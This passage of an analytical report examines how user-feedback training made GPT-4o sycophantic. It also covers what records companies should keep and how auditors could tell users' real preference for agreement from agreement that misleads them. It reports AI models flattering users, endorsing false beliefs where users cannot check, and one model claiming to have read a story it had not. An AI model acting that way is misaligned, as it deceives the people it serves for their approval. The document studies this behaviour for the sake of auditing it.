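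Lawsuits provide weaker evidence about the April changes. PolitiFact reports that the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025, and that seven other parties sued in November. By February 2026, a California judge had ruled to consolidate 13 cases. The claims are allegations, and even if proven, they would mostly show harm to users rather than the effect of a particular reward. Raine had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, before the April update. The lawsuits may still make internal records public.

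OpenAI's later statements don't make clear how it now uses thumbs ratings. In its first explanation, it promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback, but didn't say how it would measure that satisfaction. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Altman later wanted to make "better use of user signals". The phrase is short and reported second-hand, and it could mean anything from larger rewards for approval to better filtering of the ratings.

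### How the claim hardened

Later writers have described the cause with more confidence than OpenAI did. *Invisible Saboteurs* reports that the company attributed the problem to the new thumbs signal, although OpenAI had blamed the combined changes and named the signal as one example. *M-CARE* (2026), which presents AI failures as medical case reports, goes further by calling a badly calibrated feedback loop "the causal mechanism", and it lists only OpenAI's public communications as its source. It also says that GPT-4o was not pathologically sycophantic before the update, which doesn't fit the reports about GG.

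An auditor who treated these papers as independent confirmation would be counting the same company statement several times. It helps to trace each claim to the first person who could have observed it, and to keep words such as "likely" when quoting it. The source for the role of thumbs ratings in training is OpenAI, and the employees who spoke to The New York Times may offer some support.

### Records to keep

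A company that kept the right records could answer most of the open questions. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, Adler asks what sycophancy tests would have shown if OpenAI had run them. OpenAI can still run them if it saved a copy of the model. Outsiders can no longer test even the restored version in ChatGPT, because OpenAI (2026) scheduled GPT-4o's retirement from the app for February 2026.

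The company should keep the following for every release:

- **Model snapshots.** These should include the released version, its predecessor and the rejected candidates, along with their system prompts and memory settings. The auditor can then compare them all on the same prompts.
- **Reward weights and typical scores.** A signal with a weight of 0.1 whose scores vary by 10 points can matter as much as one with a weight of 1 whose scores vary by 1 point. The weights alone can therefore mislead.
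- **Ablations for each signal.** OpenAI says it often tests small training changes independently before combining them. If it saved the answers from those tests, graders could still check them for sycophancy, even though nobody was looking for it at the time.
- **Test results by group.** The company should break down the A/B results for every candidate by topic and type of user, and keep a sample of the answers.
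- **Dissenting notes.** Testers' comments should stay in their original words, with dates, including those in chat channels. The record of the launch decision should say who saw them and why the company overruled them.
- **Feedback after release.** Hourly counts of thumbs-up, thumbs-down and unrated answers, separated by model and prompt, would show whether approval changed when the behaviour did.

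The company can use saved records to explain an incident, but it also needs a measure that can trigger an investigation while the model is in use. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. OpenAI had no equivalent launch check for sycophancy before the GPT-4o launch. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its competitor Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

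## Telling exploitation from what users want

Users may reward agreement, and training on their feedback may make a model more agreeable, without the company having done anything wrong. An auditor who has shown that users give higher ratings to responses with a certain feature, and that rewarding the feature changed the model, still has to ask whether users want the feature itself or whether it misleads them.

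### Two worlds with the same ratings

Imagine two populations of users. In the preference world, users judge answers correctly and also enjoy agreement for its own sake. In the illusion world, users care only about quality, but an answer that agrees with them looks better than it is. Let the chance of a thumbs-up be

P(A = 1) = σ(a + bJ + cF),

where J is how good the user thinks the answer is, F is 1 if it agrees with the user, and c is how much the user values agreement itself. The constants a and b set the general level of approval and the weight on quality, and σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry model.

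In the preference world, J equals measured quality Q, and c might be 2. In the illusion world, c is 0, but agreement raises J by 2/b. The chance of a thumbs-up is σ(a + bQ + 2F) in both, so the two worlds could produce exactly the same prompts, answers and ratings. This leads to an argument with three premises:

1. A taste for agreement and a mistaken view of agreeing answers can produce identical ratings.
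2. The auditor sees only prompts, answers and ratings.
3. Agreement serves users in the preference world and harms them in the illusion world.

If all three hold, the auditor can't tell whether the model is serving its users or harming them.

Users who like agreement and users who are misled by it can, mathematically, give identical ratings, but the first group's preferences may have to be finely tuned to match. In the invented chatbot example, agreement multiplied the odds of approval by about 9 for wrong answers and about 4 for correct ones. A fixed taste for agreement would multiply both by the same number, so the pattern suggests that agreement made wrong answers seem correct. This isn't proof, because users who are wrong may also be less sure of themselves and want more support.

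The premise that the auditor sees only ratings is the easiest to reject, because a company can also ask users follow-up questions, tell them about errors or make answers easier to check. The argument therefore applies to auditors who have only a file of ratings, as many outside researchers do, but not to every audit.

Agreement can harm users even when they like it. Someone may enjoy hearing that a mole is harmless and still care far more about whether it is. Preference and exploitation can also both raise the same person's ratings of agreeable answers, so it is more useful to estimate how much each contributes.

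### When users act against their own preferences

Even well-informed users can choose things they don't want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares this to a party guest who empties a bowl of crisps. A host who refills the bowl may be giving the guest more of what they like, or making it harder for them to stop.

Their model is of a person scrolling through a feed. An impulsive self continues whenever an item appeals to it. A thoughtful self gets a chance to leave only when the impulse is absent, and it decides whether to open the app at all. After each item, the thoughtful self stays interested with probability q. Each item triggers the impulse to continue with probability p. While the interest lasts, an item is worth v on average, and the time it takes is worth W elsewhere. If the person uses the app, the expected session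 length T and net benefit S are

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first part of T is the number of items the person wants to see, and the second is the number they see on impulse afterwards. In this invented example, v is 4 and W is 1.

| | App A (q = 0.8, p = 0.5) | App B (q = 0.5, p = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Items the user wants to see | 5 | 2 |
| Further items seen on impulse | 1 | 4 |
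| Average session length | 6 | 6 |
| Net benefit to the user | 14 | 2 |

Swapping p and q doesn't change the distribution of session lengths, so you can't tell the apps apart even from perfect records of how long people stay, although one is worth seven times as much to its users as the other.

If App B strengthens only the impulse, sessions grow to 8 items as the net benefit falls to zero. Beyond that point the thoughtful self refuses to open the app, so the company would see engagement rise steadily until users suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only the impulse changes, engagement peaks exactly where users gain nothing. The company in the model wants only to make users happy, but it still produces this result because it mistakes what they do for what they want.

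The paper suggests several ways a company can tell which kind of app it has. The company can ask users how satisfied they were after each session. In the example, satisfaction would rise with session length for App A, but for App B it would fall beyond a certain length. The company can also ask how much time people wanted to spend and compare it with how much they did. It can suggest a break, which should make little difference to users who are still interested but help those who are there on impulse to stop. Longer sessions from fewer visitors are another clue.

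A thumbs-up is also a quick reaction, so the lesson probably applies to chatbots, though the paper doesn't test them. The model also leaves out the main problem in the illusion world, because its users know on average what the app is worth to them. Time to think can correct an impulse, but a misinformed chatbot user could reflect for a week and still approve of a wrong answer without the information needed to correct their false belief.

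### The protest over GPT-4o

The best evidence that people sincerely value an agreeable chatbot is their reaction when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. According to Willison, GPT-4o was back for all paying users by 12 August, and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" of any future removal.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. These figures include the 6% that did both. One person wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

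The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who use a protest hashtag already agree with the protest. The posts show that some users cared deeply, but not how many.

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) covers a broader group, the Reddit forum for ChatGPT users. In the week after the launch, users complained in 1,332 posts (27.2% of the total) about a product version, the removal of GPT-4o or missing conversations. About 400 of these posts (30%) involved therapy, companionship or some other emotional use, so most of the complaints were apparently about something else.

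Some users thought GPT-4o was better at the job than GPT-5. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) paraphrases a Reddit user who said GPT-4o had noticed irony and symbolism in their fiction, while GPT-5 pretended to have read a story it hadn't. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes both a Japanese user who cried all morning and an English-speaking user who found GPT-5's reasoning weaker.

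Other users objected to how OpenAI had treated them. In a larger collection of posts, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) counted 8,548 about experiences with GPT-4o and 8,787 about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust it. An auditor therefore can't use the size of the protest to measure demand for sycophancy, since people also protest when a company takes away a tool they rely on without asking them.

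On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that newer models let people adjust warmth and enthusiasm. Fortune (2026) reports that supporters sent what the host described as thousands of messages about GPT-4o during a live podcast with Altman. Some business and education customers kept access through custom chatbots until 3 April.

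The 0.1% figure suggests that few people needed GPT-4o, but it probably understates the demand. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users, who had to select it themselves. If one user in 20 paid and the figure was a share of all users, then 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o did so.

### Users who call sycophancy helpful

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* draws on 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from July to December 2025. Some people who were isolated or dealing with trauma said that validation from AI had helped them recognise abuse or get through a crisis, and a few credited it with saving their lives. One compared it to unconditional positive regard, the psychotherapist Carl Rogers's principle of accepting clients without judgement.

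The paper estimates that 9.96% of the discussion was positive about sycophancy or related behaviour and 9.46% was negative. This near tie means little, because software produced the figures by matching words, including "letter", "press" and "political", which appear in many posts that have nothing to do with flattery. The individual accounts are more informative because they show that some people notice the behaviour, understand the criticism of it and still want it.

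Even these accounts can be unreliable, because users can misremember which model did what. One user praised the April 2025 version of GPT-4o for its objectivity and said the flattery began after May, but OpenAI had already withdrawn a sycophantic update in April.

### Two replies to the case for genuine preference

One reply is that training may have created the attachment. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its removal. Their loyalty would then be a symptom of the problem. OpenAI gave this some support when it said that, in the April update, it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", which made GPT-4o's answers supportive but disingenuous.

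However, the model that users lost in August was not that update. A preference can also be real even if a product created it, as with coffee or a favourite television series. The important question is whether people would keep the preference if they knew how the company had produced it and what they lost by it. We can't tell this from the protest, which shows only how strongly people felt.

The other reply is that users can want comfort without agreeing to hear falsehoods. A chatbot can tell a grieving person that their guilt is understandable without telling them that a doctor was negligent. Some of GPT-4o's defenders make a similar distinction. A mental health practitioner in the Reddit study praised the model for saying that seeking support took courage, and contrasted this with simply telling people they are wonderful.

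Users may prefer a warm model because they want warmth. A company can test this explanation by randomly giving each user one of three versions: plain and accurate, warm and accurate, or warm and willing to endorse false beliefs. If users like both warm versions equally, they wanted the warmth. If they prefer the one that endorses false beliefs, the auditor still has to find out whether they knew the beliefs were false.

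### Evidence that can separate the two worlds

In the most direct test, the company picks answers that graders have found to be wrong, explains each error to the users who rated the answer, and asks them to rate it again to see whether they still approve. The numbers below are invented.

| Wrong answers | Approval before | Approval after learning of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the user | 80% | 35% |
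| Did not agree | 30% | 20% |
| **Premium for agreement** | **50 points** | **15 points** |

If users already knew how good the answers were and preferred them anyway, telling them would leave the premium at 50 points. If the premium came entirely from users misjudging the answers, telling them would eliminate it. Here, 35 of the 50 points seem to depend on users not knowing how good the answers were.

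Part of the fall could be embarrassment or annoyance at the correction. Being asked for a new rating can also make people grade accuracy, even if they had wanted comfort. Asking a random control group to rate again without a correction would show how much ratings change without one. It would also help to ask users whether they want similar answers in future. The remaining 15 points are ambiguous too, since some people defend their first choice.

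A larger premium for agreement when users can't check the answer is another sign of illusion. If people like agreement for itself, they should reward it about as much in a spreadsheet formula they can test as in a legal opinion they can't. But hard-to-check questions are often also personal, and people may want more support with those. In Chatbot Arena, the preference for agreement was strongest for invalid moral or interpersonal claims, which fits both explanations. A better test gives all users the same question and shows a random half of them a reliable source or a test result beside the answer. If the premium is smaller for that half, the missing information was part of its cause.

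Regret is useful evidence because it comes from the user rather than an expert. In *Who's in Charge?*, some people who had sent messages drafted by Claude later said things like "it wasn't me". One person in the Reddit study said that ChatGPT's flattery had convinced them their project would succeed, and that they abandoned the project when they realised this. But people also regret following sound advice that turned out badly, and they don't regret errors they never discover. The auditor should ask a random sample of users about regret after the outcome is known, including users whose chatbot had disagreed with them.

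Users' considered choices can reveal a conflict like the one Kleinberg and colleagues describe. Before a conversation starts, the company could ask users whether they want the chatbot to challenge them when it thinks they are wrong. Suppose 70% say yes, but those users later give 12 points more approval to answers that don't challenge them. Their ratings would then be a poor guide to what they asked for.

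Many people already write custom instructions to reduce sycophancy without being prompted. By the Reddit study's rough count, about 8% of the discussion concerned such instructions. Writing them takes more effort than clicking a thumbs-up, so they are probably a better sign of a considered preference. Still, people may ask for honesty because it sounds admirable and then find that they don't enjoy it. A choice made calmly also may not always reflect what someone really wants. For example, a person who asks for blunt feedback may reasonably want something gentler after a funeral later that week.

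The last kind of evidence is a feature that grows when training gives more weight to the feedback signal. An auditor needs this growth to show that the reward changed the model, but growth alone doesn't distinguish exploitation from what users want, because training would also give users more of what they want. The auditor can learn more from where the feature grows. If agreement with false beliefs rises by 10 points on questions users can't check and 1 point on questions they can, the model has learned to agree where users are least able to object. The training data might contain more feedback on the uncheckable questions, so the auditor should compare the two kinds of question with similar amounts of feedback on each.

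### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

All of this assumes that agreement raises approval. In observational data, something the logs don't record could explain all of the extra approval that agreeing responses receive. In the #keep4o posts, talk of lost choice tended to accompany talk of users' rights, but Lai similarly warns that how active the users were, the size of their audience or other events that week could explain the link.

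Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to fully explain a finding. Suppose users approve of 60% of wrong answers that agree with them and 40% of other wrong answers, a ratio of 1.5. Mood could confound this comparison, because cheerful users may phrase things in ways that invite agreement and may also click thumbs-up more often.

Assume that agreement has no effect at all, and that cheerful users approve g times as often as others. If they make up a share m₁ of the users who got agreement and m₀ of the rest, mood alone would produce the ratio

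(1 + m₁(g − 1)) / (1 + m₀(g − 1)).

If cheerful users approve twice as often as others (g = 2) and make up 20% of those who didn't get agreement, the bottom of the fraction is 1.2. The top must then be 1.8 to give a ratio of 1.5, so mood could explain the finding only if 80% of the users who got agreement were cheerful (m₁ = 80%).

The auditor can also calculate a threshold that doesn't depend on a guess about m₀. For an observed ratio R, it is

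R + √(R(R − 1)),

which is about 2.4 when R is 1.5. A confounder can't explain the whole finding if it multiplies approval by less than 2.4 and is also less than 2.4 times as common among users who got agreement. The auditor should repeat the calculation for the end of the confidence interval nearest to 1. If the interval starts at 1.2, the threshold there is only 1.7.

Whether 2.4 is a lot depends on the product, and one way to judge is to compare it with the effects of variables in the logs. Suppose long-standing subscribers approve 1.5 times as often as other users, and make up 40% of the users who got agreement and 30% of the rest. By the same formula, leaving subscription length out of the analysis would create a ratio of only 1.04. A hidden confounder would have to be far stronger than subscription length. But several weak confounders can add up, and a user's mood may well affect whether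 they give a thumbs-up more than anything a company records.

The calculation covers only confounding, so mislabelled answers or selection into rating could still produce the extra approval. A high threshold also can't distinguish the preference world from the illusion world, because agreement causes the extra approval in both.

### Who decides what is good for the user

Most of the tests above treat the informed, reflective user as the authority, which is a moral choice as well as a technical one. Kleinberg and colleagues make this choice openly by counting the thoughtful self's preferences as the person's actual ones. *Who's in Charge?* is more cautious and says the high ratings it found could reflect a lasting human desire to defer.

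The company has the most power to decide, and many users resent that. One of Lai's posters compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who says, "No, you don't know what you want. I know what you want!" Altman has tried to address both concerns. TechRadar's *Sam Altman is ‘uneasy’ about the way people use ChatGPT* quotes him as planning to "treat adult users like adults", which would sometimes include pushing back so that they get "what they really want". PC Gamer quotes him as saying it would be bad if people thought they felt better after talking to ChatGPT but were unknowingly being nudged away from their longer-term well-being, "however they define it".

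It is sensible to let users define what they want, but someone still has to judge whether a particular answer moved them towards it. OpenAI earns money from people who keep using its product, so it shouldn't be the only judge. Experts are more independent, but they may assume that the bluntness they prefer is good for people. As Batzner and colleagues point out, researchers haven't drawn a clear line between sycophancy and personalisation. Two auditors may therefore disagree about whether the same answer flatters the user or adapts to them.

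Auditors can resolve part of the disagreement by separating facts from tone. Whether a drug interacts with alcohol doesn't depend on what the user would like to hear, and a chatbot should say something false only when the user has knowingly asked for it, as in a role play. Users are the best judges of how warm or blunt an answer should be, and a warmth setting lets them choose without putting accuracy at risk. The Reddit study makes the related proposal that chatbots should be less agreeable where a mistake could damage someone's health.

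The hardest questions to judge are those such as whether to leave a marriage or cut off a parent, because there may be no agreed answer and other people are affected. A user may remain satisfied for years, even on reflection, with advice that was unfair to someone outside the conversation. For these topics, the auditor could report separately what users approved at the time, what they endorsed later, and what independent advisers thought of the advice. If the results differ, the company should have to say which of these standards it trained for.
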